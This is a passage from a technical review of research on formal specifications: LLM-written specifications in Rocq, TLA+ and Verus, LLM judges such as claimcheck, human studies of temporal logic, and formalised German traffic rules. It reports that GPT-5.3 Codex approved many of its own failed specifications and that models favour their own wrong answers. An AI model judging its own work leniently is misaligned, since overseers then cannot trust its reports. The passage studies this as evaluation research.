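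A rough calculation suggests that Gemini's main difficulty was the Rocq language. Of its 128 specifications that compiled, 46 (36 percent) passed, slightly better than the experts' rate. This comparison overstates Gemini's ability if the easier problems were also easier to express in Rocq. Yang and colleagues also call syntax the first bottleneck. Among the three leading models, 45 percent of compilation errors came from mixing up types, such as Rocq's different kinds of whole number.

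The third stage eliminated nothing, which Yang and colleagues take as a sign that specifications passing every positive test are usually tight enough. But a failed proof counts in a specification's favor at this stage, so the result is weaker evidence than a pass at the second stage.

Some specifications that compiled were plainly wrong. In one problem, the task is to return the first of the longest strings in a list. Claude 4.5 Opus wrote a specification requiring every position of the chosen string to be no later than any position of a longest string. In the list ["a", "a"], the chosen string "a" occurs at positions 0 and 1, so the rule requires 1 ≤ 0, and no output can satisfy it.

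### English into TLA+

In SysMoBench, models were given a system's code to describe. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) instead tested 30 models on translating English comments into TLA+, using a collection of 205 specifications. At best, 26.6 percent of outputs parsed and 8.6 percent passed the model checker TLC.

Both percentages are averages over 25 open models, some with only one or two billion parameters, on the 26 specifications set aside for testing. The best models did much better.

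| Models | Parsed | Passed TLC |
|---|---|---|
| 25 open models, with the best prompting style for each measure | 26.6% | 8.6% |
| Best open model for each measure | 92.3% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 26.9% |

The 53.8 percent result came from a small DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters. This doesn't show that the model is better than GPT-5, because the researchers tried four prompting styles on the open models and only one on GPT-5. In three of the four styles, no open model passed TLC. But the paper attributes 97 to 99 percent of those failures to the test setup, for example because TLC couldn't find a file it needed, so the zero pass rates are weak evidence about the prompts or the models.

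Scores on the group's next benchmark, *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026), depended considerably on the grading rules. Three leading models wrote specifications from descriptions of 100 systems, and the researchers ran TLC on the 300 results, using a file that lists by name the properties to check. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 16 percent correct, and reached 26 percent when the researchers told it the names in advance.

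In 64 percent of the three models' failures, the specification was well formed but its names didn't match the file. For example, one specification of a clock called its main formula "Spec" where the file used "HC".

Of the 30 outputs that passed, 18 did so trivially. Nine described systems that never left their starting state, and the other nine checked only that the variables held the right kind of value. Without those 18, the pass rate falls from 10 percent to 4 percent. Under a stricter rule, which requires the checked property to make a difference to the result, the rate is 1.7 percent, but that figure counts 12 outputs as failures because the researchers couldn't apply the rule to them.

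### Newer models with tools

Most of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and they usually had one attempt at each specification. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models as agents that wrote specifications for Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust. The agents could read the documentation, run the verifier, see error messages for three sample tests and revise their work for up to 75 minutes.

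The 581 tasks come from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. Contestants can submit "hacks", which are inputs designed to break a rival's program after it has passed the official tests. Each successful hack supplies a wrong output from a real program. Agarwal and colleagues also extended Verus so that specifications could run on tests as ordinary programs do, which largely removes the problem of weak provers.

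| Model | Passed tests of what to accept | Passed all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |
| Three open models | 24.8–31.8% | 21.5–25.5% |

The difference between the two columns is the share of specifications that accept everything they should but also something they shouldn't. For GPT-5.3 Codex, this is almost a fifth of the tasks. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a program that finds the first position of a number in a sorted list. Counting from zero, the first 20 in [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] is at position 1, but a specification that only requires the number to be at the reported position would also accept position 3.

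GPT-5.3 Codex could often write a correct program for a task even when its specification for that task was wrong. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 tasks that it had specified incorrectly and that had a single correct output for each input. It solved 153 of them in Python.

Gemini's score is far above the 28 percent that an earlier Gemini reached with COINS, but we can't credit the whole difference to the newer model. The later test also offered tools and repeated attempts, used a different language and didn't depend on proofs. Contest problems also make the task easier, because their writers state the rules carefully and thousands of contestants look for gaps. None of these studies tested specification writing by a model as recent as GPT-6 Astra, so their scores probably understate what the best models can do.

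### When the program is wrong

People verifying a program usually don't know whether it is correct. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recreated this situation in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* with 1,403 C programs, 903 of which give wrong answers. They gave the models each program and its English requirement, but didn't tell them whether the program worked. A good specification should make verification fail for a faulty program.

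For 26 percent of the faulty programs, GPT-5.5 wrote a specification that the researchers could classify as faithful, with the model's thinking mode switched off. The true share may be higher, because the automatic classification reached no verdict on 42 percent of the specifications that parsed. The faulty program passed verification in 33 cases. The specification was too weak in six of these and copied the program's mistake in the other 27.

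With correct programs, GPT-5.5's specifications passed verification 36.6 percent of the time when it was given only the code, and 25.2 percent when it was also given the English requirement. A task that counts the cells in a rhombus of order n shows why. A rhombus of order 1 is a single cell, and each later order adds all the cells that share a side with the previous shape. The program returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 wrote a specification requiring the result to equal that formula, and the verifier approved it at once. Given the requirement as well, it defined the count step by step, as the requirement did, and the verifier couldn't prove that the formula matches this definition.

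The second specification is closer to what the user asked for. The first repeats the program's formula, so the proof would have succeeded even if the formula had been wrong. Amster and colleagues point out that existing tools such as SpecGen and AutoSpec keep whichever candidate the verifier accepts. For a faulty program, this rule favors specifications that are weak or copy the fault.

Wang and colleagues compared the formal route with HoarePrompt, which has a language model reason in English about a program's state at each step. HoarePrompt was better at predicting whether a program met its requirement, though it offers no proof.

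### Translating the specification back

If no tests exist, a model can compare the specification with the request. The simplest way is to show it both and ask whether they agree. But reading "sort a list" first primes the model to interpret the specification as one for sorting, so it may overlook a missing condition.

Amster and colleagues' tool, claimcheck, separates the two jobs:

1. One model receives only the formal text and describes in plain English what it guarantees.
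2. Another model, the judge, receives that description and the original request, and decides whether they promise the same thing.

One request was to remove the front element of an array. The contract required the result to equal a[0..a.Length − 1], which in Dafny means everything except the last element. The first model described the contract that way, so the judge had two short English sentences to compare, one about removing the front element and one about removing the last.

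The benchmark has 3,234 rows, each pairing a request with a formal text. The Dafny rows come from textbook programs, and the Lean, Isabelle and Rocq rows come from problems in the Putnam mathematics competition. The researchers or their sources created defective rows by altering either the request or the formal text, for instance by changing a number. They also rewrote 1,029 of the faithful formal texts without changing their meaning, such as by adding "and true", so that a judge could not score well just by spotting which texts had been edited.

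The score is the average of the percentage of faithful rows that the judge accepts and the percentage of defective rows that it rejects. A judge that accepts everything scores 50.

| Language | Rows | One model sees both texts | The same, with a list of hints | claimcheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | 1,296 | 79.7 | 83.2 | 87.9 |
| Isabelle | 920 | 81.5 | 85.3 | 91.3 |
| Rocq | 656 | 79.6 | 83.0 | 88.0 |
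| Dafny | 362 | 84.0 | 88.9 | 93.1 |

The hints list harmless rewrites and common kinds of mismatch. The judge in claimcheck also receives this list, so the fairest measure of the tool's benefit is its lead of 4.2 to 6.0 points over the column with hints. Hiding the request from the first model seems to help, since the share of defective rows that the judge caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points when the researchers showed that model the request.

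The Dafny rows are the clearest reason to want such a check. All 182 defective rows pass verification, but claimcheck caught about 172 of them (94.5 percent).

Most of claimcheck's gain, however, came from raising fewer false alarms. On Lean it missed about 77 of 665 defects, while the single model with hints missed about 27. Someone can dismiss a false alarm after a few minutes of reading, but a missed defect can lead to a proof of the wrong thing. For a safety-critical system, the single model with hints might therefore be the better choice on Lean, despite its lower average score.

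The benefit also depends on the judge, which was Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the main results. With the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna, claimcheck beat a single call without hints by 18.6 to 25.2 points. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest judge tested, it came within a point of the single call with hints on every language. Both comparisons used a variant that also shows the judge the formal text. That variant had done worse with Claude, so the standard version might have kept a small lead. Still, the single call already scored 92 to 96, which leaves little room for improvement.

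These high scores come from short texts, usually with one planted defect, and many of the defects are easy to find. In Isabelle, 92 percent of the defective examples are just the opposite of the original statement. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task, in which models have to match individual phrases of a mathematical text with parts of its formal version and find each mismatch in context. GPT-6 Astra did best of eight models, but its F1 score for finding defects was only 47.8 percent. When an item had two or more defects, the model found all of them 4.5 percent of the time. A single verdict on a long specification could easily hide this kind of failure, because a judge that finds only one of three defects would still be right to reject the text.

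### Errors that the writer and the checker share

Suppose a model writes 100 specifications and 20 are wrong. If a second model checks them and misses one wrong specification in ten, two remain on average. A third model that checks equally well reduces that to 0.2 if its mistakes are independent of the second's. But if all three models misread the same ten requests in the same way, those ten specifications will pass, and adding more checkers that share the misreading won't catch them.

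The most direct evidence comes from Agarwal and colleagues, who had GPT-5.3 Codex judge its own specifications. It approved 49 of 191 that had failed a test. It may have favored its own work, or it may have been a lenient judge in general. *Verification Mirage* (2026) separates these explanations using questions about medical images. Models accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, even after adjustment for each judge's leniency and how convincing each model's errors were.

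A checker from another company should help, but perhaps less than hoped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make more similar errors when they come from the same developer, and also when they are more accurate. The two best models available may therefore make many of the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors between models from different vendors, and between language models and another kind of automatic judge.

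*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports more encouraging results. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of 16.1 percent on research tasks and 20.6 percent on coding tasks, so a second judge would catch much of what the first one missed. But a low overlap doesn't establish that the judges' errors are independent. If overlap means shared errors as a percentage of all errors made by either judge, two independent judges that are each wrong 10 percent of the time would overlap by about 5 percent, and two that are each wrong 30 percent of the time would overlap by about 18 percent.

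This comparison of different models' errors didn't involve formal specifications. Nor does claimcheck's benchmark test whether a judge shares the misunderstandings of a model that wrote the specification, because fixed rules or the designers of the source benchmark introduced its defects. Mathesis, an earlier system that Amster and colleagues cite, came closer to testing this because its developers used Lean statements that models had written and people had labelled. With the older DeepSeek-V3 in every role, translating the statements back had an F1 score of 0.65, compared with 0.85 for showing the judge both texts.

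Hiding the request from the first model doesn't help if the writer misunderstands the request. If the writer takes "remove duplicates" to mean keeping one copy of each number, claimcheck's first model will accurately describe a rule that keeps one copy. The judge will probably accept this description because it matches the usual reading of the request. Only a user who wanted [1, 3, 4] from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] could tell that the description is wrong, and only by reading it.

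## Studies of people checking specifications

A person can check a specification by reading it or by looking at examples of what it accepts and rejects. Researchers have studied how well people do both.

### Reading rules for a game

Research on learning formulas often assumes that people can read the learned formulas. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested this assumption on 62 adults. They recruited volunteers from the general public and emailed research groups in formal methods. They classified 13 of the 62 as familiar with formal methods.

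Participants saw a small grid on which a blue team plays capture the flag. Blue has to reach the flag and bring it home without running into a red player, and the red players never move. Next to the grid was a set of STL rules for blue's movements, and participants chose one of three answers:

- Every plan that obeys the rules wins the game, so the rules are valid.
- Some plans that obey the rules lose the game.
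- No plan can obey the rules.

Suppose the rules require blue to reach the flag within 20 steps and avoid red during those steps. These rules are too weak because they allow blue to pick up the flag safely and then run into red on the way home, even though it is easy to think of a plan that obeys them and wins.

Each person judged 30 specifications from a set of 60. They were right 45 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the 60 were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50 percent.

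Participants leaned towards approving. They were right more often than wrong when the rules were valid, but not when the rules allowed a loss, where most answers were wrong. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may look for one winning plan and stop when they find it. This tendency to approve makes reading a poor way to catch specifications that are too weak, and verifiers don't catch them either.

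Participants were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, and the 13 people who knew formal methods were very confident in both cases. Familiarity was only weakly associated with higher scores. Siu and colleagues also describe earlier experiments by Rick Vinter on computer scientists trained in Z, another specification language. Those experts sometimes reverted to everyday habits of reasoning, and their years of experience predicted their accuracy better than their type of training did.

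Participants saw some rules as raw formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees like the ones Bombara and colleagues' program learns. They preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to how well they did, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem. Longer formulas weren't significantly harder either, although the longest had only 49 symbols.

Siu and colleagues also searched a database for papers from 2012 to 2022 that connect temporal logic with interpretability, explainability or transparency. They found 25 that claimed people could interpret formal specifications. Three of these cited relevant social science, and none had tested the claim on anyone except the people who wrote the paper. A single search will have missed some papers, but the lack of testing is still striking because researchers use this claim to justify their methods. It also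 weakens the case for preferring short formulas.

### Drawing routes before answering

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, including Siu, then tried to make the task easier by having people work through examples (*STL: Still Tricky Logic*, 2024). They gave 55 people a similar game with only two possible answers, valid or invalid. The rules used words such as "always" and "eventually" in place of symbols, and each person judged ten cases.

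Two of the three groups had to draw routes before they could answer. A person had to draw three winning routes that obeyed the rules to call the rules valid, but only one losing route that obeyed them to call the rules invalid. One such losing route proves that the rules are too weak, while three winning routes don't prove that every other route allowed by the rules wins. For one of these groups, the software also rejected any route that broke the rules.

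| Group | Average accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing, without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65 percent, where guessing would give 50. The groups' accuracies didn't differ significantly, though drawing roughly doubled the time people spent. These figures leave out eight people who gave up, so each group had 15 people or fewer. By a rough calculation, drawing with feedback could lower accuracy by as much as 6 points or raise it by as much as 16, so a dramatic improvement is unlikely but a useful one is still possible.

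The tendency to approve did not clearly recur. Hurley and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between valid and invalid rules, perhaps because the task had changed or because there were fewer participants and cases. But when the rules were invalid, wrong answers were accompanied by routes that followed the rules more often than right answers were. Many people who answered wrongly evidently understood the rules well enough to follow them, but still missed the routes that lose.

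One participant used a better strategy, imagining that the robot was trying to get caught and checking whether the rules would allow it. A verifier searches for violations in much the same way. Hurley and colleagues suggest having software find such cases and show them to people, for instance by generating routes with low robustness, which only just satisfy the rules.

### Common mistakes with temporal operators

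In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied what people misunderstand about LTL, which accuracy scores don't show. They did so after two of them attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker's introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed at the time.

The study had four rounds of questions over two years. Three rounds were with students from a university logic course, and one was with 29 researchers who had used or studied LTL. An initial round with 90 students helped identify good questions. In later rounds, participants translated short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas.

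| Task | Errors by 57 students | Errors by 29 researchers | Errors by 11 students thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| English into formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Greenman and colleagues sorted the wrong answers by type. These were some of the most frequent:

| Mistake | Example |
|---|---|
| Leaving out "always" | Writing G(p ⇒ q) for "once p happens, q holds forever", which needs G(p ⇒ G q) |
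| Thinking that "until" can wait forever | Believing that p U q allows p to hold forever without q ever happening |
| Thinking that "until" switches something off | Believing that p U q requires p to stop when q starts |
| Choosing the wrong step | Writing p ∧ q for "p, and then q at the next step", which needs p ∧ X q |
| Thinking that "eventually" means the first time | The red light below |

Leaving out "always" was the most common mistake in writing formulas, among both students and researchers. It can make a specification much too weak, because a rule meant for the whole run may then apply to only one moment.

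The red light question asked for a formula meaning that the light is on in exactly one state, which need not be the first. One researcher wrote:

F(red ∧ X G ¬red)

This means that at some point the light is on, and from the next step it is off forever. A light that flashes three times and then stays off also satisfies the formula, because the last flash meets the condition. The answer would be right if "eventually" referred to the first time the light is on, and three other answers from researchers made the same assumption. A correct formula keeps the light off until its only flash:

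¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red)

Using English words for operators can also cause mistakes. In one round, the students used the language Electrum, which uses "after" for the operator X. Some wrote the equivalent of "red after not red", as one would in English. Electrum put an "and" between the two parts without warning and accepted a formula with a different meaning. The board that oversees the related language Alloy agreed to make such formulas a syntax error.

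People made fewer mistakes reading formulas than writing them, which supports having a program write the formula and a person review it. But translating a formula into English is easier than working out everything it permits, which participants had to do in the capture-the-flag study. Someone could translate F(red ∧ X G ¬red) correctly and still not realize that it permits a light that flashes red three times.

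Greenman and colleagues' participants also had to work without tools that an engineer might use, such as *STL Debugger*, which shows example signals for a formula. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) reports that this tool helped the paper's authors refine their formulas for dangerous traffic situations, even though they had backgrounds in logic. This is a self-report without a comparison group, but it fits the kinds of mistake in the table, since a plot of a light flashing three times would immediately expose the problem.

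### Choosing a program with the help of tests

A person can also judge examples without seeing a formula. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, built a tool called TiCoder that asks programmers about tests:

1. A language model writes several candidate programs and several tests, each with an input and an expected output.
2. TiCoder runs every test on every program.
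3. It picks a test that divides the programs as evenly as possible into those that pass and those that fail.
4. The programmer says whether the test's expected output is right.
5. TiCoder removes the programs that contradict the answer, and can then ask about another test.

Dividing the programs evenly is useful because either answer removes about half of them. The approved tests also form a partial specification, which can be used to check later versions of the code.

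In the user study, 15 programmers each did three tasks. For each task, they received a one-sentence description and five AI-written or reference programs, and had to find the only correct one. Each person did one task without TiCoder, one by marking two tests as right or wrong, and one by supplying the expected outputs for two tests.

| Help from TiCoder | Correct evaluations |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
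| Person marks tests as right or wrong | 84% |
| Person supplies the outputs | 64% |

Only the improvement from 40 to 84 percent was statistically significant. Participants also reported less mental effort with either version of TiCoder and did not take longer. Lahiri, who worked on the tool, describes all 15 as professional developers, but the study lists nine as academics and the rest as working in industry. Each percentage is based on roughly 15 answers, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

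Removing faulty programs explains only part of the improvement. If people answered the questions correctly, TiCoder removed one or two of the five programs, so a random choice would have been right 25 to 33 percent of the time instead of 20 percent. The tests probably also helped people understand the task. Without them, some people had trouble working out what "increasing contiguous subsequence" meant until they thought of an example.

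Supplying an output can be harder than approving one. In one task, the program had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For [1, 2, 4, 6], the answer is 0. Everyone shown 0 as the expected output approved it, but half of those who had to supply the output wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have approved 3 if TiCoder had suggested it.

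In another task, both suggested outputs were wrong, and everyone asked to mark them rejected them. According to one test, "Hello_world" consists of two sequences of lowercase letters joined by an underscore. The capital H makes this mistake easy to catch, so the result is little evidence that people would catch subtler ones.

The researchers in this study supplied the intent, and each question had a correct answer. The people who wrote 3 had overlooked that the count starts from 0. The study therefore shows that examples can help people apply a description they are given, but it didn't test whether examples help people express their own intent.

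Fakhoury and colleagues also ran TiCoder on hundreds of programming problems, with a correct program answering its questions in place of a person. On one set of problems, the first choice of a version of GPT-4 was right 67 percent of the time without TiCoder, 82 percent after one answer and 84 percent after five. They call these figures an upper bound because a real person sometimes answers wrongly.

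### Questions that separate two formulas

Roy and Huang apply this approach to temporal logic. Their program works as follows, and the person never has to read a formula:

1. The person labels a few starting traces as acceptable or unacceptable.
2. The program lists every formula of a given size that fits the labels and takes one of the smallest as its current guess.
3. It picks another formula from the list and searches for a trace that one of the two accepts and the other rejects. If there is no such trace, the formulas mean the same thing, and it drops the second one without asking.
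4. Otherwise, it asks the person to label the trace.
5. It discards every formula that contradicts the label. If its current guess is among them, the rival becomes the new guess.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until no remaining formula differs from the guess, then adds larger formulas, up to a maximum size.

To find a trace on which two formulas disagree, the program tries possible events one step at a time and tracks what each formula still requires. Take F deliver ("eventually deliver") and ¬pickup U deliver ("no pickup until a delivery"). If the shift starts with a pickup alone, the second formula has already failed, but the first can still be satisfied by a later delivery. The two formulas therefore disagree on the trace "pickup, deliver". The program tries shorter traces first, which keeps the questions short.

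Roy and Huang demonstrate the method on the robot that may carry only one object at a time:

G(pickup ⇒ X(¬pickup U deliver))

The run started with one trace labelled acceptable, "pickup, deliver", and one labelled unacceptable, in which the pickup and delivery happened at the same moment. The program's next question was whether something required was missing, and the answer was that a delivery should follow a pickup. The program used this hint to search first among formulas that require a delivery after every pickup.

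At one point, the program's guess was G(pickup ⇒ F X deliver), which requires a delivery at some step after each pickup but allows other pickups in between. To compare this guess with another candidate, the correct formula, the program requested a label for "pickup, pickup, deliver", which satisfies only the guess. The label was "unacceptable", so the correct formula became the new guess. The run took 16 labels, including the two at the start, compared with 20 without the hint.

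A few labels can narrow down millions of candidate formulas because each label may remove a large share of them. If every label halved the list, 20 labels would reduce a million formulas to one. For the largest rules in the experiments, the program generated up to 5.1 million formulas and needed 21 labels on average.

Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 target formulas. For 20 of them, the program could request labels for any sequence of events. For the other 16, it could request labels only for sequences that were possible in a simulated world, such as a small office or a taxi route. When it compared all the remaining candidate formulas, it found one equivalent to the target in every run. After ten starting sequences, it needed an average of 6.2 more labels for the 20 unrestricted targets and 2.5 for the other 16.

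Random questions would have been much less effective. Roy and Huang also tried a faster version that compared the guess with only three rivals before stopping, and often returned a wrong formula. They then checked its answers on random traces. In the simulated worlds, 60 random traces exposed only 3 of 135 wrong answers. The undetected formulas misclassified at most about one random trace in 500.

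These experiments had no human participants. A program with access to the target formula supplied the labels without error. Roy and Huang also set the maximum formula size one above the target's, so the searched class always contained the target. A real user's rule might lie outside the class. Roy and Huang leave tests with people and unreliable labels to future work, so their results show how well their method chooses questions, but not how well people answer them.

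### Formulas compared with examples

| Study | Who answered | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siu and colleagues | 62 adults | Decide whether every permitted plan wins | 45% correct, with three options |
| Hurley and colleagues | 55 adults | Decide whether every permitted plan wins | 65% correct, with two options |
| Greenman and colleagues | 29 researchers | Translate LTL into English | 85% correct |
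| Fakhoury and colleagues | 15 programmers | Find the correct program after marking two tests | 84% correct |
| Roy and Huang | A program | Label traces | All 36 targets found |

The studies in this table differ in their participants, tasks and numbers of possible answers, so the table doesn't show that examples are nearly twice as reliable as formulas. TiCoder's users, for instance, were choosing a program instead of checking a temporal rule. None of the studies gave people both examples and formulas for the same specification, which would be the obvious way to compare the two.

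There is still good reason to expect examples to be easier to check than formulas. To approve a formula, a person has to consider every behavior it permits, while a question about an example concerns only one. Software searches through the possibilities instead, and does so more thoroughly than people do.

The drawback is that people see only the examples the software selects. Suppose all five of TiCoder's candidate programs have the same bug. A test that exposes the bug doesn't distinguish between the programs, so TiCoder gives it the lowest score and probably never shows it to the user. Roy and Huang's program can likewise choose between its candidates without showing the user a trace they all accept, even if the user would find that trace appalling. Someone reading the final formula might notice what is missing. It therefore seems sensible to use examples to choose a formula and then show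 people the formula along with some extreme cases it allows.

Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026), in *FlowCheck*, try to avoid formulas in a different way. Their tool is for people who have an AI agent write a web application and never read the code. Users click on parts of the application to state constraints, such as that the "Apply" button for a discount code must change the displayed total. The tool detected all 30 violations the researchers planted, with no false alarms. But only 11 of the 23 failures they had seen in earlier AI-written applications were of a kind that it can fully express and check. The planted violations also test how well the tool checks a constraint, not how often users state the wrong one.

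People may be better or worse at checking specifications at work than they were in the game studies. Participants in those studies had a clear definition of winning, which Hurley and colleagues chose so that every question would have a correct answer. Someone judging whether a robot is being careful enough has no such definition. But engineers usually know their system, can consult colleagues and have more than a few minutes. They may also look harder for faults when an oversight could injure someone. The 45 percent figure is therefore good evidence against assuming that formulas are easy to check, but a poor estimate of how often an engineer's review would fail.

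### Wrong, uncertain and inconsistent answers

Both of the methods that ask about examples can fail because of a single wrong answer. In TiCoder, a wrong answer removes every correct program from the list. In Roy and Huang's method, a wrong label removes the correct formula, and later labels cannot restore it.

If a person mislabels 5 percent of traces and the mistakes are independent, the chance of labeling 16 in a row correctly is 0.95¹⁶, or about 44 percent. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer would raise this to about 89 percent, though it would take up to 48 questions. But people who misunderstand a trace will probably misunderstand it again when the question is repeated. The error rate may also be higher than for ordinary traces, because the program selects cases on which plausible rules disagree.

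Hints can also be wrong, but they do less damage if the program uses them only to decide which formulas to compare first. When Roy and Huang used incorrect hints this way, every thorough run still found the target, but only 58 of 100 runs did when they used an incorrect requirement to restrict the search. A designer could treat doubtful labels similarly, by lowering the rank of any formula that contradicts one instead of discarding the formula. This would tolerate some mistakes, but it would take more questions and no longer guarantee finding the right formula.

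Sometimes the person doesn't know the answer. TiCoder's design lets them reply "undefined" when the request doesn't cover an input, such as the square root of −4 for a program that handles only real numbers. That reply removes no candidate programs. Fakhoury and colleagues also consider it essential to let people skip a question. Roy and Huang's program accepts "unsure" as a response to a request for a hint, but each label has to be yes or no. If people could skip labeling "pickup, pickup, deliver", the program might be left with two rules, one that lets the robot carry several objects and one that doesn't. It could report both, but somebody would have to choose one for a verifier to use.

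People can also change their minds. If the robot's owner accepts a trace and later rejects it, no formula fits both labels, and the program can detect the conflict. A change is harder to detect when the two answers concern different traces, since some formula will often fit both. The person may also have had no view until the question came up, like the clients Galois describes. None of these experiments covers that situation, because the researchers always fixed the right answer in advance.

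The owner's answers may be consistent even when the program can't find a formula that fits them. Suppose the owner lets the robot carry any number of objects, as long as it makes exactly as many deliveries as pickups in each shift. The owner would accept "pickup, pickup, deliver, deliver" and reject "pickup, pickup, deliver". No LTLf formula can express this rule for shifts of every length, because it requires unlimited counting. With enough labels, the program would run out of formulas that fit, just as it might if the owner had made a mistake, so it would have to ask the owner whether the cause was a mistake or a rule that LTLf can't express.

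## Specifications in use for vehicles, chatbots and AI agents

Engineers writing rules for a self-driving car, a customer-service chatbot or an AI agent often start with an existing text, such as a traffic code or a company policy, and translate it into formal logic. The text covers much of what people want, but someone has to decide how to handle the cases it leaves out.

### German traffic law in temporal logic

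Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, wrote rules for German motorways in metric temporal logic, which resembles LTL but can attach time limits to its operators. They worked in four steps:

1. Collect the relevant passages from German traffic regulations, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and court decisions, with advice from lawyers.
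2. Restate each rule precisely in ordinary language, so that lawyers can check it.
3. Define the basic statements, such as "in the same lane".
4. Combine these statements into formulas.

Under German law, a driver must stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop safely even if it brakes suddenly. The formal rule makes an exception when another car cuts in, which gives the driver 3 seconds to restore the gap. In simplified form:

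G((same lane ∧ behind ∧ ¬recent cut-in) ⇒ safe distance)

The safe distance is v²/(2b) − u²/(2c) + vt, where v is the car's own speed, u is the speed of the vehicle ahead, b and c are how hard each can brake, and t is the reaction time. Maierhofer and colleagues set b to 10 m/s², c to 10.5 m/s² and t to 0.3 seconds, a reaction time that is plausible for a computer but optimistic for a human driver. With these values, two cars travelling at 120 kilometres an hour need a gap of 12.6 metres. With a reaction time of 1 second, they would need 36 metres.

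Even so, many human drivers broke the rule. Maierhofer and colleagues checked recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, each several seconds long.

| Rule | Vehicles that obeyed it |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.92% |
| Keep to the speed limit | 77.92% |
| Don't brake abruptly without reason | 94.93% |
| Don't drive faster than traffic to the left | 99.17% |
| Don't impede the flow of traffic | 99.79% |
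| Don't stop; don't reverse or turn around; leave a lane for emergency vehicles | 100% each |
| All of the above | 36.56% |

These figures suggest that a program that tried to learn the law from the recordings, and required 90 percent confidence, would report neither the distance rule nor the speed limit. Leaving out a few reckless drivers wouldn't help much, because the violations were spread across many vehicles. About 63 percent of vehicles broke at least one rule, and the failure rates for the separate rules add up to about 65 percent, so hardly any vehicle can have broken two.

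The perfect scores in the table show that these rules raise no false alarms in ordinary traffic, but not that they would catch a violation. No vehicle in the recordings stopped or turned around, and traffic was never congested enough to require an emergency lane.

The same problem affects a figure for stop signs. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, report that about 90 percent of recorded vehicles obeyed a rule to stand still for 3 seconds before the stop line. But most of the vehicles never passed a stop sign, so more than a fifth of those that did must have broken the rule. Some rolled through slowly, and others stopped on the line or just after it. The researchers chose the 3-second threshold themselves, so a driver who stopped for 2 seconds would break the formal rule without necessarily breaking the law.

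### Gaps in the law

In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020), Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll split each German traffic rule into a condition and a requirement. They then searched the regulations for exceptions and added them to the condition. The ban on passing on the right, for example, doesn't apply in dense traffic, in acceleration lanes or on multi-lane roads in towns.

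This work exposed several gaps. The regulations require an overtaking driver to go "substantially" faster than the other vehicle but give no number. A court had set the minimum difference for trucks at 10 kilometres an hour, and Esterle and colleagues used the same figure for cars because they had no other. They also found no official value for "dense traffic", so they defined it as at least eight other vehicles within 20 metres.

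Esterle and colleagues also found a contradiction in the traffic regulations. Where a lane ends, drivers must let each other merge in turn, but traffic on a motorway's main carriageway has the right of way over traffic joining it. The regulations don't make merging in turn an exception to this right of way. The researchers suggest that lawmakers clarify this, since a better translation into logic could only make the conflict more obvious.

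They then checked their rules on traffic recordings from Germany and China. Drivers kept less than the safe distance about 8 percent of the time in the German recordings and 4 percent in the Chinese ones. In both countries, about a quarter of lane changes left too little room for the vehicle behind.

A high violation rate can mean that drivers break the law or that the formula is wrong. Esterle and colleagues say a rate near 100 percent would probably indicate a mistake in the formula, and the recordings helped them correct some of their definitions. But they had not yet worked out how many violations were false alarms or how many real violations the rules had missed, so we can't calculate the rules' precision (the share of alarms that are real) or recall (the share of real violations they catch).

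*Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022), a study of recordings from the self-driving car company Waymo, also found frequent deviations from the speed limit. It concludes that self-driving cars need knowledge of human behavior as well as the traffic rules to drive more like humans. This may be right, but a count of deviations can't show which ones people would want a car to imitate.

### Passing a stopped car

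Sometimes a car can't obey every rule at once. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that the self-driving car company nuTonomy used on its vehicles. A rulebook is a set of rules, some of which rank above others. Each rule scores a plan by how badly the plan breaks it, with zero for full compliance.

Suppose a stopped car partly blocks a lane that has a solid line on its left. A self-driving car can stay inside the line only by passing 40 centimetres from the stopped car, but another rule requires a clearance of 1 metre.

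| Plan | Is the car blocked? | Distance over the line | Shortfall in clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
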